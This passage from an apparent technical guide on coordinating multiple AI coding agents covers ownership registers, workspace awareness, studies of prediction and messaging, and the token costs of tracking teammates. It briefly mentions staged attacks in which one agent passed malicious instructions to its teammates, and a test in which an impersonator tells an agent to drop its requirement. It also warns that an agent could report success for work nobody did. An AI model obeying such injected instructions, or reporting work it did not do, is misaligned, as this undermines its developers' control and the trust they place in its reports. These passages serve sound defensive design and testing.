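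Stale records of ownership cause different problems. Suppose the two agents have agreed that B will edit the sorting call, and then B's developer moves B to another task. If A's record doesn't change, A keeps waiting for an edit that B won't make. If A takes over but B's record doesn't change, both may edit the call when B returns. Cursor's abandoned locks also left agents waiting, on a larger scale.

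An expiry time keeps an ownership record from staying in force indefinitely after its owner is gone. B might own the sorting call for ten minutes and have to renew its claim if it needs longer. If B crashes, the claim lapses without anybody having to notice the crash. The designer must choose the period carefully, because a short one may run out while B is still working. If that happens, the harness should reject B's save, as it would reject a save based on an old version of the file.

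One change of role often leads to others. Johnson and colleagues point out that a new member may replace somebody's manager or contact, which can change goals, actions and available resources. If the departing manager was a sub-group's only link to the rest of the team, the sub-group may lose contact altogether. The harness should therefore tell the agents affected by a change about it rather than wait for them to check. In the sorting job, it should also update the record of promises. If the call passes from B to A, B no longer owes A the combined line, and A may now owe B the descending option.

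### Ownership and authority entries for the sorting job

Agent A already knows from the presence entries which agents are changing the program and for whom, and it can learn what B is able to do from B's card or a list of B's tools. A needs two more entries. The first matters because, in ParallACT, agreement on who would edit the disputed code was associated with higher success.

| Part | Who owns the sorting call? | May this sender change A's job? |
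|---|---|---|
| Question | Which agent may edit the call now, and until when? | Does this account have the right to change what A must build? |
| Source | A shared register that both harnesses use, with an expiry time for each claim. | A list of account IDs and what each may ask for, which only A's developer can edit. |
| Update rule | A's harness checks just before A edits the call, and alerts A when the owner changes or a claim expires. | A's harness checks whenever a request arrives, and again before any action that A can't undo. |
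| Decision | If A owns the call, A writes a line that meets both requests. If B owns it, A sends B its requirement and leaves the call alone. If nobody does, A claims it. | If the sender has the right, A follows the instruction. If not, A keeps its original requirement and tells its developer about the request. |
| Test | B owns the call, and a tester stops B before it saves. A fails if it edits the call before B's claim expires, or is still waiting afterwards. | A tester takes the developer's display name and tells A to drop the case-insensitive setting. A fails if the finished program puts "Zoe" before "adam" in ascending order. |

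The designer should also send the second instruction from the developer's real account and check that A obeys it. An agent that refuses every change would pass the test in the table but be useless to its developer.

The register needs a rule for claims that arrive together, such as accepting the first and rejecting the second. Neither A nor B can impose a rule on the other, so their developers have to agree on one before the job starts or adopt one that the program's owners have already set. If the developers can't agree on who should own the call, the agents should stop and report the dispute to both developers.

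## Workspace awareness: what teammates are doing to the shared work

Suppose B is running, has promised to save the combined sorting line, and owns the sorting call for the next ten minutes. A leaves the call alone and writes tests that each call `list_customers(names)`. Meanwhile, B changes the function to `list_customers(names, descending)`, with no default value for `descending`. A's tests will all fail with an error because they leave out that argument.

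A's records of presence, promises and ownership are still correct. B is running, its promise covered only the sorting line, and it has the right to edit the function. With only informal, social and group-structural awareness, A would write code for a function that had changed and not detect the problem. A also needs workspace awareness, which here means knowing what B is changing.

Such mismatches caused many of the failures in the ParallACT benchmark. In 53% of the Opus agents' failures on complementary tasks, the two halves merged without a conflict but had mismatched names, function arguments or data formats. For example, one agent's lookup function might return a list when the other agent's code needs a dictionary. Some pairs agreed on a correct joint design and still failed because of changes to variable names, quotation marks or the order of imports. Few agents would announce a change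 of quotation marks, but a teammate could see it in the file.

### Sixteen questions about a shared workspace

Workspace awareness includes knowing who is changing the customer file and how, so A needs more than a message that the file has changed. Gutwin and Greenberg divide this knowledge into "elements" and pair each with a question a collaborator might ask. The table lists all 16, and its last column suggests what each could mean for a coding agent.

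| Element | Question | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is anyone in the workspace? | Carries over: the register of running agents |
| Identity | Who is participating? | Carries over: each agent's ID and developer |
| Authorship | Who is doing that? | Carries over: the agent that made the edit |
| Action | What are they doing? | Carries over: the edit or command in progress |
| Intention | What goal is that action part of? | Carries over, but the agent or its developer has to state the goal |
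| Artifact | What object are they working on? | Carries over: the file and function |
| Location | Where are they working? | Needs a substitute: which copy of the program |
| Gaze | Where are they looking? | Lapses |
| View | Where can they see? | Needs a substitute: what is in the context window |
| Reach | Where can they reach? | Needs a substitute: permissions |
| Action history (how) | How did that operation happen? | Carries over: the log of commands |
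| Artifact history | How did this artifact come to be in this state? | Carries over: the file's past versions |
| Event history | When did that event happen? | Carries over: timestamps |
| Presence history | Who was here, and when? | Carries over: start and stop times |
| Location history | Where has a person been? | Mostly lapses: the log of edits covers it |
| Action history (what) | What has a person been doing? | Carries over: the agent's recent edits |

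Gaze doesn't apply to agents because they have no eyes to follow. The closest equivalent is a log of the files an agent has opened, which is more useful as evidence of its view.

A person's view is the part of the workspace on their screen, which updates as soon as someone else edits it. An agent's view is the text in its context window, which can be out of date. If B read the file at version 12 and the file is now at version 14, B still sees version 12. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) proposes a shared workspace for agents that do office work, in which every search, edit, review and submission identifies the version it shows or changes. A's harness could use this record to determine which version B had read, but not whether the text was still in B's context window, because harnesses often remove old text to make room.

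For an agent, reach is the set of files it has permission to change. Gutwin and Greenberg note that people can sometimes reach things they can't see, which is normal for agents. For example, agent B may have read only one function but have permission to reformat the whole program.

If two agents save their work through one developer's account, the file's history will show the same author for both, so the harness should record each agent's ID.

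Most jobs don't need all 16 elements. Gutwin and Greenberg advise designers to base the level of detail on how closely the participants interact, and the frequency of updates on how often each element changes. An element that never changes needs no support. For example, if B can edit only one file throughout the job, the designer can put that in A's instructions at the start and doesn't need an entry for B's reach.

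### Why the list stops at the present

None of the 16 elements concerns the future. Gutwin and Greenberg left such elements out because they thought designers were unlikely to be able to support them. People can work out the past and present from what they perceive, but a belief about the future "involves inference, extrapolation, and prediction". Their earlier list had included expectations. Intention also blurs the line between present and future. The table of elements defines it as the goal behind a present action, but a later table in the same paper gives its question as "What is she going to do?"

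People use workspace awareness to predict each other's actions. Someone who sees a colleague reach towards a pair of scissors may hand them over. Gutwin and Greenberg also watched air traffic controllers in Calgary, who take over each aircraft from a regional controller when it comes within 35 miles of the city. When an aircraft appeared at the edge of the radar screen, the Calgary controllers often moved the cursor over it and waited for the signal to accept it. They had seen this procedure many times, and a wrong guess would have wasted only a small hand movement.

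A language model can write out a prediction whenever prompted, so it may seem sensible to put teammates' future actions back on the list and have A predict B's next edit before choosing its own.

### Two agents in one house

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea separately from two other ways of informing an agent about its partner. The agents did household tasks in a simulator, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. One agent controlled a robot and the other a simulated human. Only the simulated human could clean, fill or pour things and switch them on or off. Both agents knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects, and they couldn't send each other messages. They were always told in their instructions that another agent was working on the same task and might already have done parts of it.

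The researchers then switched three additions on and off:

- **Seeing the partner.** When the two were in the same room, each agent received a short description of what the other was doing, such as "Picking apple_0". When they were apart, it learned only that its partner was acting in another room.
- **Sharing object knowledge.** When the two were in the same room, each received everything the other knew about the objects' positions and states. Nothing showed which facts had come from the partner.
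- **Predicting the partner.** Before choosing its own action, each agent had to name the partner's next one.

The three additions make eight combinations. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran all eight on the same 1,000 tasks with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and DeepSeek V3.2. Both agents in a pair used the same model.

The next table gives the results without prediction. "Wasted effort" is the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily, and "steps" is the average episode length in simulator time.

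| Measure | Information added | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | None | 60.9 | 76.0 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| | Object knowledge | 54.3 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| | Partner's state | 58.8 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| | Both | 62.3 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Wasted effort (%) | None | 62.3 | 39.4 | 44.3 | 38.2 |
| | Object knowledge | 69.6 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.8 |
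| | Partner's state | 58.5 | 36.5 | 33.0 | 28.1 |
| | Both | 58.5 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 27.5 |
| Steps | None | 4,214 | 3,056 | 4,118 | 3,857 |
| | Object knowledge | 4,914 | 3,041 | 3,081 | 2,951 |
| | Partner's state | 4,022 | 3,425 | 3,193 | 3,112 |
| | Both | 3,781 | 3,095 | 2,911 | 2,794 |

### Seeing the partner and sharing facts

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model, with the largest drops, of 10 to 11 percentage points, for Gemini and DeepSeek. Szlatincsán and colleagues explain that an agent that knows what its partner is doing can avoid duplicating it. But task success rose by at most 1.3 points, which is too small to mean much in a single run.

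Sharing object knowledge shortened episodes by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, with almost no change in success, because the agents no longer had to search for objects their partner had already found. For these models, either of the two additions alone provided most of the time saving, and having both added little.

Much of the saving came at the end of an episode, when usually only the simulated human was still working. Many of its special jobs have to wait until the robot has brought an object to the right place. With DeepSeek, the two additions together cut the share of the simulated human's planning steps that came after the robot had finished from 28.0% to 17.1%.

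The small Llama model did worse when it had only the shared object knowledge. Its success rate fell from 60.9% to 54.3%, the lowest of the 32 runs, and its wasted effort rose to nearly 70%. The simulator had transferred the facts instantly and without errors, so the problem must lie in how the model used them. Szlatincsán and colleagues call this an attribution failure. If a cup appears in the agent's list of objects, the list doesn't show whether the partner has already started to deal with it, so both agents may try to. When the small model could also see its partner's state, its success rate rose to 62.3%.

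This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Labeling each shared fact with its source would be a good test. The problem may not be limited to the weakest model, because the large Llama model also wasted more effort when it had only the object knowledge, though its success didn't drop.

Another experiment helps separate knowledge of the house from knowledge of the partner. The researchers gave the two Llama models a complete and current list of every object. Episodes with the large model became 43% shorter, but its wasted effort fell only from 39.4% to 35.6%. Letting it see its partner as well reduced wasted effort to 31.5%. Even when both agents knew where everything was, they could still pick the same object. Similarly, an up-to-date copy of the program wouldn't stop A and B from starting to fix the same function at the same time.

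### Why predictions did harm

Requiring a prediction lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Information the agents already had | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.9 | −3.1 | −4.4 | −7.1 |
| Object knowledge | +1.9 | −4.8 | −4.1 | −6.6 |
| Partner's state | −2.2 | −3.7 | −2.1 | −5.2 |
| Both | −5.1 | −4.7 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

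Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents committed too early. In one episode, the task was to put a candle, its holder and a plant on a table in the living room. An agent predicted that its partner would search the living room, so it chose the kitchen. This divides the work sensibly if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, part of the task may go undone because the agent believes its partner is handling it. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which fits this account, in which the agents left work to each other more often than they got in each other's way.

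The one exception was the small Llama model with only object knowledge. The shared facts didn't show whom the newly listed objects concerned, and having to predict its partner may have made the model consider this. Its wasted effort fell from 69.6% to 62.7%, but the gain in success was smaller than the margin of error.

The predictions were usually wrong. One of the two scoring methods also accepted the action the partner was already carrying out. When only the next action counted, no model named even its type, such as "pick" or "navigate", more than 35.4% of the time. With the complete list of objects, the best figure was still only 45.9%.

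The difference between the two scores shows how easily an evaluation can overrate an agent's foresight. An agent that sees its partner walking down a hallway can answer "navigate" without predicting anything. When the large Llama model had the complete list of objects, seeing its partner improved its score by 6.6 to 8.6 points if current actions counted, but not at all if only the next action did. A shouldn't assume that a description of what B is doing now shows what B will do next.

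Requiring predictions hurt some models' performance less when they had better information. DeepSeek lost 7.1 points with neither addition and 2.4 with both, and its predictions also became more accurate. With the complete list of objects, the large Llama model lost at most 1.6 points. A stronger model might lose nothing, or even gain, but no version of this experiment showed a clear benefit from requiring predictions.

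Some of the damage may have come from the instructions rather than from prediction itself. The agents that made predictions also received a list of their partner's possible actions, which made their prompts longer. They had to fit their reasoning, prediction and choice into 250 tokens, while other agents could use all 250 for their own choice.

### How far the results apply to other agents

The researchers ran each combination only once, and the standard error of a single success rate is 1.2 to 1.6 points, so small differences between two runs mean little. The pattern across 15 of 16 comparisons is much more convincing. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a result at least this one-sided about once in 2,000 experiments. They aren't fully independent, because they share models and tasks, but chance would still be a surprising explanation for the whole pattern.

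"Seeing the partner" also gave each agent the objects in the other's field of view when the two were in the same room, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing more of the room.

The simulator identified every object and described every action to the agents correctly, which a camera in a real kitchen would not do. Coding agents work in conditions closer to the simulator than to a real kitchen, since a harness can record B's edits exactly. But a harness can't determine B's purpose from an edit, whereas "Picking apple_0" makes the immediate purpose fairly obvious.

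A bigger difference is that the household agents weren't allowed to send messages, so they had to guess their partner's next move. A can ask B what it plans to edit, and a stated plan is usually better evidence than a guess, though CooperBench's pairs often ignored or broke such plans. The result is therefore stronger evidence against replacing observation and questions with forecasts than against using forecasts at all.

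### Observe first, then predict

A designer should therefore make sure A can see what B is doing before asking A to predict what B will do. This order also suits the list of elements, since a harness can use records to fill in most of those that still apply to agents. The exception is intention, which B or its developer has to state.

The harness should also keep facts about the work together with facts about who is doing it. A list of changed functions could mislead A, as the list of objects misled the small Llama model. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest labelling shared observations with their source, which would take little effort. But a name alone may not be enough, since the edit history in ParallACT led to more overwriting. The label should therefore also include the purpose, as in "agent B, adding descending order for its own developer".

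Forecasts can still guide preparation that is easy to undo. The Calgary controllers moved the cursor early but didn't accept the aircraft until the signal came. If A expects B to add a descending option, A can draft a test for it. But if A expects B to add a case-insensitive setting, A should still include its own. Szlatincsán and colleagues advise treating predictions as hypotheses to confirm by observation before acting.

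A's harness should store a forecast separately from its record of B's edits, and delete the forecast when B's next edit arrives. Otherwise "B will probably add `key=str.lower`" could turn into "B has added `key=str.lower`" after a few steps, and A would report success for work that nobody had done.

### Workspace entries for the sorting job

The sample entry for agent A covers B's saved changes to the sorting call. A also needs separate entries for B's work in progress, B's view of the file, and the purpose of earlier edits.

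| Part | What is B changing now? | Which version has B read? | Why is this line here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which functions has B changed in its own copy but not yet saved to the shared program? | Has B read the file since A last changed it? | Which agent wrote this part of the sorting call, and for which request? |
| Source | A diff of B's copy, which B's harness makes available with the time. | The version number that B's harness records whenever B reads the file. | The file's history, with the agent's ID and a one-line description of its request. |
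| Update rule | A's harness checks before A writes code that uses a shared function, and again before A reports that it has finished. | A's harness checks after each of A's saves, and again before A reports that it has finished. | A's harness checks when A finds code in the call that it didn't write. |
| Decision | If B has changed the function's arguments, A asks B for a default value or adapts its own code. If not, A carries on. | If B has an old version and is still working on the file, A tells B what has changed. If B is up to date, A sends nothing. | If the code serves another request, A keeps what it does. If it is an earlier attempt at A's own request, A may replace it. |
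| Test | A tester has B add `descending` without a default while A writes its tests. A fails if any call in the finished program stops with an error. | B reads the file just before A saves its setting. A fails if it reports success without telling B about the change. | A receives a file that already contains B's `reverse=descending`. A passes only if the finished program can give Zoe, bob, adam. |

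The designer should also run each test with the problem removed. If B gives `descending` a default value of `False`, A's existing calls still work and A should leave them alone. If the history shows that the line is A's own failed attempt, A can replace it.

A's forecasts about B also need testing. The tester can give A every reason to expect B to add the case-insensitive setting, then have B finish without adding it. A fails if "Zoe" still comes before "adam" in ascending order.

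The entry for B's current changes can mislead A, because B's copy is only a draft. B may add a required argument, see that it breaks other calls and remove it a minute later. If A has already rewritten ten calls to fit, it must change them all back. The harness should mark such changes as unsaved, and A should ask B about them before doing work that would be hard to undo.

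## How the information reaches an agent, and how much to collect

Agent A's specification now has 13 entries about B, and A still has to make the sorting case-insensitive. If A looked up all 13 before every step, it would spend more effort on B than on the program. In a team of 100, A would have 1,287 entries, 13 for each of its 99 teammates. A designer has to decide how each piece of information reaches A and which teammates A can ignore.

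Two of the four characteristics of awareness are that people maintain it by interacting with their environment and that it is a secondary goal, serving some other task. Someone moving cards on a planning board notices a colleague's moves without stopping. But each time A looks at a teammate's work, it uses a tool call or part of its context window that it could have used for its own job.

### How people keep up

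In 1976 the psychologist Ulric Neisser described perception as a cycle in which what people know directs where they look, and what they find changes what they know. Gutwin and Greenberg use this perception-action cycle to explain how people stay aware of each other. For example, someone who knows that a colleague is rearranging the March column glances at it, sees that two cards are gone, and looks for them under April.

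An agent can follow the same cycle. If A knows that B is changing the sorting function, it can reread the file, find the new `descending` argument and then search for other code that calls the function. But each look takes a step, and A needs some knowledge to start from, because an agent that has never heard of B has no reason to reread the file.

Gutwin and Greenberg describe three ways people learn what others are doing in a shared workspace: they watch someone act, they see an object change, and they hear or read what someone chooses to tell them. At the planning board, a person may see a colleague's hand reach for a card, notice later that the card has moved, or hear "I'm putting the launch back a month." The first two require no extra effort from the colleague because they come from the work itself. Telling somebody takes extra effort, but only the spoken remark explains why the card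 moved.

### Dourish and Bellotti's shared editor

Dourish and Bellotti argued in 1992 that groupware should rely more on signs that come from the work. Some writing systems of the time relied on writers to report what they had done, for example by describing each change in a log. Some also gave each person a fixed role, such as "author" or "reviewer". A role shows colleagues what kind of work someone may do, but not what that person is doing, and it prevents people from helping in other ways.

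They objected to deliberate reports for three reasons. Writing a report is extra work done for other people's benefit, and the writer has to guess what those people will find relevant. The report also arrives when the writer sends it, which may not be when a reader needs it. They proposed "shared feedback" instead, in which everyone's actions show up in the shared document and each reader picks out what is useful.

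They studied this approach with groups of three designers who had worked together before. The designers used ShrEdit, an editor that let several people type in one document at once. They sat in separate places, connected by audio or video, and after some practice each group had 90 minutes to plan an unstaffed post office. ShrEdit didn't assign roles. It showed each person's text to the others almost as soon as it was typed, and a designer could jump to a colleague's place in the document or follow the colleague's view.

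In videotapes of four groups, designers kept switching between working alone, discussing who would do what, and focusing together on a single item. These switches were unpredictable, and the designers relied on knowing the state of each other's work to make them.

The study had no comparison group that used reports or fixed roles, so it can't show that shared feedback works better. The designers also talked a lot, and even used interruptions and grunts to keep track of each other. The visible document made this conversation easier to follow but did not replace it.

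The objections don't all apply equally to agents. An agent doesn't resent writing reports, though each one uses up steps and tokens. Guessing what is relevant is harder for agents than it was for the designers, because the designers all had the same brief, while B can't read A's instructions. Timing is also a problem, as the unread messages in ParallACT showed.

### Four routes to an agent

A designer can get information about a teammate to an agent in four ways.

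| Route | Useful for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message from a teammate | Plans, purposes and questions | The sender has to guess what the recipient needs, and the recipient may read it too late |
| Shared record that agents look up | Owners, promises and findings that must outlast a conversation | Agents have to keep it current and know when to look |
| Change to the work itself | What the program contains now | It doesn't show its purpose, and agents on separate copies can't see it |
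| Notice inserted by the harness | Anything the agent must know before its next step | The designer has to write the rule in advance, and needless notices distract the agent |

A notice delivers information from another source. A harness can copy a message, a new line in a record or a diff into the result of the agent's next tool call. This comes closest to overhearing a colleague, because the agent learns something without deciding to look.

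How information is delivered seems to matter for people as well. Krancher, Dibbern and Meyer (2018), in *How Social Media-Enabled Communication Awareness Enhances Project Team Performance*, studied 51 project teams and then another 35, each working on a task for several weeks. Some teams had a feed that showed all their messages in one place. More communication about the task once work was under way was associated with better performance only in these teams. The researchers controlled who had the feed but not how much each team wrote, so the study doesn't prove that writing more improved performance. It does suggest that messages are of little use to a busy team that can't easily keep up with them.

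### AgentRadio: listening while working

Ren and colleagues compared AgentRadio, which delivers messages between an agent's steps, with a baseline in which agents had to stop working to listen. To answer the study's 124 questions about 11 real programs, agents had to run the software and trace what it did. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every fact on a list that experts had checked.

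The four agents in a team first explored the program separately, then agreed how to divide the question. Each agent worked on its own part, and then they reviewed each other's findings and approved a joint answer. With AgentRadio, a small background program waited for messages that mentioned the agent.

| Set-up | Opus 4.6, correct (%) | Opus 4.6, cost per question | DeepSeek V4 Pro, correct (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost per question |
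|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32.3 | $2.96 | 29.0 | $0.42 |
| Four agents, work divided but no discussion | 39.5 | $5.38 | 31.4 | $0.77 |
| Four agents, stopping to listen | 51.6 | $15.59 | 39.5 | $1.93 |
| Four agents, listening in the background | 62.1 | $19.45 | 50.8 | $2.46 |

Background listening cost about a quarter more than stopping to listen. With Opus, the team correctly answered 15 questions that the baseline got wrong and missed two that the baseline got right. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

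One question concerned MinIO, a program for storing files. In the baseline, one agent thought of turning on a log of individual requests, but tried the wrong setting and gave up without telling anyone. Another found the right setting but never suggested using it. The team then wrongly agreed on an answer that left out the log. With background listening, an agent turned the log on for everyone and posted the records, and the team's answer got all 16 facts right, compared with 11 in the baseline.

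Messages also did some harm. Across all the questions, the Opus team gained 47 facts over the baseline but lost 23. Ren and colleagues suspect that some messages drew agents away from evidence they were about to find.

The experiment changed slightly more than the method of delivery. Agents with background listening were also told to post discoveries as soon as they made them, while the baseline agents stopped posting until the review. The gain therefore comes from sharing findings during the work, which requires one agent to post them and another to receive them. Automatic delivery also couldn't help when no agent had the right idea. On a question about Grafana, a program for displaying data, every agent in both teams drew the same wrong conclusion, and both teams missed the same four facts.

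### AECP: records that the harness acts on

An agent can receive a message in time and still ignore it, as agents in several CooperBench pairs did. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies more on the harness. Its agents can only fill in two kinds of structured record, which the harness acts on, and can't write free messages to each other.

A "knowledge artifact" records a finding and the part of the program it concerns. For example, the finding might be that `getUserProfile` returns `None` for a user who doesn't exist. When another agent opens that function, the harness shows it the finding. The author can attach a short test, and the harness doesn't store the finding if the test contradicts it.

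A "contract artifact" declares a function's name, arguments and return value, so others can write code that uses the function before it exists. When the author submits the function, the harness compares it with the contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If the author revises the contract, the harness alerts the agents that have registered as depending on it, and they can't finish until they have read the new version.

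These rules would help with B's change to `list_customers(names, descending)`. If B's contract listed only `names`, the harness should reject the new version. If B revised the contract, A would have to read the revision before finishing. But the harness checks contracts by reading the code without running it, so it would not detect that B had left `key=str.lower` out of the sorting call.

Xue and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole Python project from a written description. They used five models and gave each team a leader and three workers. The table shows the average share of hidden tests that the finished projects passed.

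| Set-up | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 47 |
| Team with free messages | 41 |
| Team with separate copies and a manager who merges them | 48 |
| Team with AECP | 52 |

The AECP team passed 28.2% more tests than the team with free messages and finished 16.5% sooner. But the team with free messages was a weak baseline, since it did worse than a single agent. AECP's advantage over a single agent was 10.6%, and it used 46% more tokens.

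AECP also used fewer tokens than the team with separate copies in 14 of 15 comparisons. With Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, a shared workspace and knowledge artifacts together reduced the team's use from 12.31 million tokens to 9.17 million, mostly because agents repeated less of each other's code exploration. Contracts reduced it further, to 7.96 million.

The comparison with free messages changed both what agents could write and what the harness did with it, so it doesn't show that banning messages helped. A team with both contracts and messages might do better still. The ban did have a clear benefit in 20 staged attacks, where one agent tried to pass malicious instructions to its teammates. The agent succeeded in 19 with free messages and in none with AECP. But Xue and colleagues did not test instructions hidden inside the artifacts.

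AECP also depends on a leader that gives each module a single owner. A and B have no leader and need to change the same line, so they have to negotiate, and neither kind of artifact is a good place to ask a question. A designer could keep messages for their proposals and questions, and use contracts to record what they agree on.

### Watching only some teammates

AECP's agents register what they depend on, and its harness uses this register to determine whom to alert. Kaminka and Tambe studied what an agent can do without such a register, when it can rely only on its teammates' behaviour. In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000), they asked how much of this behaviour an agent needs to watch, which they called the monitoring selectivity problem.

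Their agents flew simulated helicopters. In one run, two attackers and a scout were to fly to a point where the attackers would land while the scout went ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so it missed the point and flew on with the scout. None of the agents noticed, because each took the lack of messages to mean all was well. People watching such runs usually saw the problem quickly, in this case because one attacker had landed and the other had not.

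Kaminka and Tambe gave the agents a similar ability. Each agent has a library of the team's plans and each role's part in them, and it lists every plan that fits a teammate's visible behaviour. For example, an attacker on the ground may be waiting at the point or obeying an order to halt. A scout in the air may still be on its way to the point or already have gone ahead to look for the enemy. The agent then has to choose one explanation for the whole team.

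If an agent always chooses the explanation in which the team agrees most, it never raises a false alarm but may miss a real disagreement. If it always chooses the explanation with the least agreement, it catches every disagreement but raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe proved both results, and also that a single observer can't avoid both errors with any fixed rule that considers only how much the team agrees.

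One experiment covered all eight combinations of agents failing to detect the point. An attacker that assumed the most agreement missed two disagreements, and one that assumed the least raised two false alarms. When the scout also watched, it caught both disagreements the attacker had missed, because it could see that the attackers weren't doing what its own plan required of them.

This led to their main theorem, which says when a team can detect every disagreement without false alarms even though its members watch only some of their teammates. It has five conditions:

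1. All members are supposed to follow the same team plan at any given time, with no sub-teams following plans of their own.
2. For any two of the team's plans, there is at least one "key agent" whose behaviour under one plan can't be mistaken for its behaviour under the other.
3. Every member watches all the key agents.
4. The plans that a watcher considers possible for a teammate always include the one the teammate is really following.
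5. Each watcher assumes as much agreement as the behaviour allows.

Let M(B, P) be the set of plans that a watcher considers possible while agent B follows plan P. B is a key agent for plans P₁ and P₂ if M(B, P₁) and M(B, P₂) have no plan in common.

To see why this is enough, suppose agent X follows P₁, agent Y follows P₂, and both watch a key agent for those two plans. If the key agent follows P₁, Y can see that it isn't following P₂. If it follows P₂, X can see that it isn't following P₁. If it follows some other plan, its behaviour can't fit both P₁ and P₂, so at least one of X and Y notices a mismatch. Whoever notices must then tell the others, because the theorem guarantees only that at least one agent will notice.

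In the helicopter team, an agent can tell all the plans apart by watching the scout and one attacker, because the two attackers behave alike. By the same reasoning, it would need to watch only two helicopters in a team with one scout and 98 attackers.

The theorem could apply to some coding jobs, such as one where 100 agents must all switch from `list_customers(names)` to `list_customers(names, descending)`. An agent that keeps writing calls to the function shows in its code which version it is following, but one that corrects spelling in comments does not. If every agent watches one agent that writes calls, at least one agent will notice any disagreement about the version.

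The theorem doesn't cover most of what A needs to know about B. A and B have different jobs, so their behaviour isn't supposed to match. The theorem also can't reveal a mistake the whole team shares, and coding agents rarely have a complete library of the plans their teammates might follow.

Kaminka and Tambe also measured how far observation can replace messages, using two of their own teams in a simulated football league. One group of players in the 1997 team took an average of 32.8 units of game time to agree on a new plan without messages and 5.8 with them. In the 1998 team, whose players kept better track of the game, the same group took 13.3 and 3.7. Losing messages significantly worsened the 1997 team's scores but not the 1998 team's, so better observation made messages less necessary.

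### What tracking costs

Tracking every teammate takes more tokens as the team grows. For a rough estimate, assume that a record of one teammate takes 200 tokens, and that the harness adds a complete updated copy to the agent's context window ten times during a job. In a team of *n* agents, each agent that tracks all the others then reads 200 × 10 × (*n* − 1) tokens. The table compares this with tracking only three teammates whose work affects the agent's own.

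| Team size | All teammates, per agent | All teammates, whole team | Three teammates, per agent | Three teammates, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| 100 | 198,000 | 19.8 million | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| 1,024 | 2,046,000 | 2.1 billion | 6,000 | 6.1 million |

In a team of 100, tracking only three teammates instead of all 99 saves each agent 192,000 tokens, or 97%. This assumes that each agent still depends on only three others as the team grows, which is likely only if the work divides well. If every agent edits the same configuration file, for example, each one depends on all the others.

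The harness can also save tokens on the teammates that matter. If a record changes only twice during the job, the harness can send it once at the start and once after each change, which takes 600 tokens instead of 2,000. It can delete old copies too, so that the records of 99 teammates occupy 19,800 tokens of the context window at any one time instead of building up to 198,000. The model still has to read each new version.

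Failing to track a teammate that matters can use more tokens than it saves. Suppose that missing a change would cause 50,000 tokens of rework, and that tracking one more teammate takes 2,000 tokens. Tracking that teammate is worthwhile if it has more than a 4% chance of preventing the rework. By this standard, A should certainly track an agent that edits the same function, but probably not one that translates the help pages.

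### Fixed budgets and very large teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured coordination overhead in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task. The team of four in the table uses 24,000 tokens on tracking, five times that budget. On small tasks, agents have room for only very short records and few refreshes.

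The next table gives averages across their six benchmarks. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Structure | Turns per task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6 |
| Separate agents whose results are put together | 11.4 | 37.0 |
| Agents that talk to each other | 26.1 | 47.7 |
| Agents that report to a coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3 |
| Coordinator and direct talk | 44.3 | 45.2 |

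On average, agents that communicated used about four to six times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded about as often, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did at least 39% worse.

Kim and colleagues estimated that the total number of turns grows roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7. This is slower than in the token calculation, where full tracking makes the team's total grow with almost the square of its size, but still much faster than the team itself grows. They concluded that on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning, which fits the fall in success from two to four agents in CooperBench. But the limit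 varies by model. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

They also reported that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn. The evidence for this is thin, because none of their team structures averaged more than 0.41. A designer shouldn't treat the figure as a limit on messages.

At the other extreme, Zhan, Song and colleagues (*Agensh*, 2026) ran leaderless teams of up to 1,024 agents. Each team had six hours to rebuild an existing program from scratch by running it and observing its behavior. On pandoc, which converts documents from one format to another, the share of hidden tests passed rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024. Across five programs, the average rose from 19.31% with one agent to 28.78% with 128.

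These results are consistent with those of Kim and colleagues, who divided a fixed budget among more agents. Zhan and colleagues fixed only the time, so a larger team could use far more tokens. Very large teams may be worth having when speed matters more than cost. Even so, going from 128 to 1,024 agents raised the pandoc score by only 4.12 percentage points, though some of the extra agents started almost two hours into the run.

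Agents in Agensh post short notes on a shared board to claim a piece of work, state a fact, report a failed attempt or describe a finished change. No agent keeps a record of each teammate. The harness limits a note to 100 characters, or 300 for a finished change, but agents can open a longer version. Reading the board returns at most the latest 2,000 notes, and agents can search for older ones.

At about four characters per token, 2,000 notes of 100 characters each take about 50,000 tokens, well within the model's input limit of 272,000. Full records of 1,023 teammates would take more than seven times that limit.

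The short limit also matters because the harness adds each new note to the result of every other agent's next call to the shared tools. A 100-character note is only about 25 tokens, but 1,023 agents reading it use more than 25,000 tokens in total. Agents are therefore instructed to use the coordination tools only when their information could greatly affect others, and to keep working when another agent claims an unrelated task.

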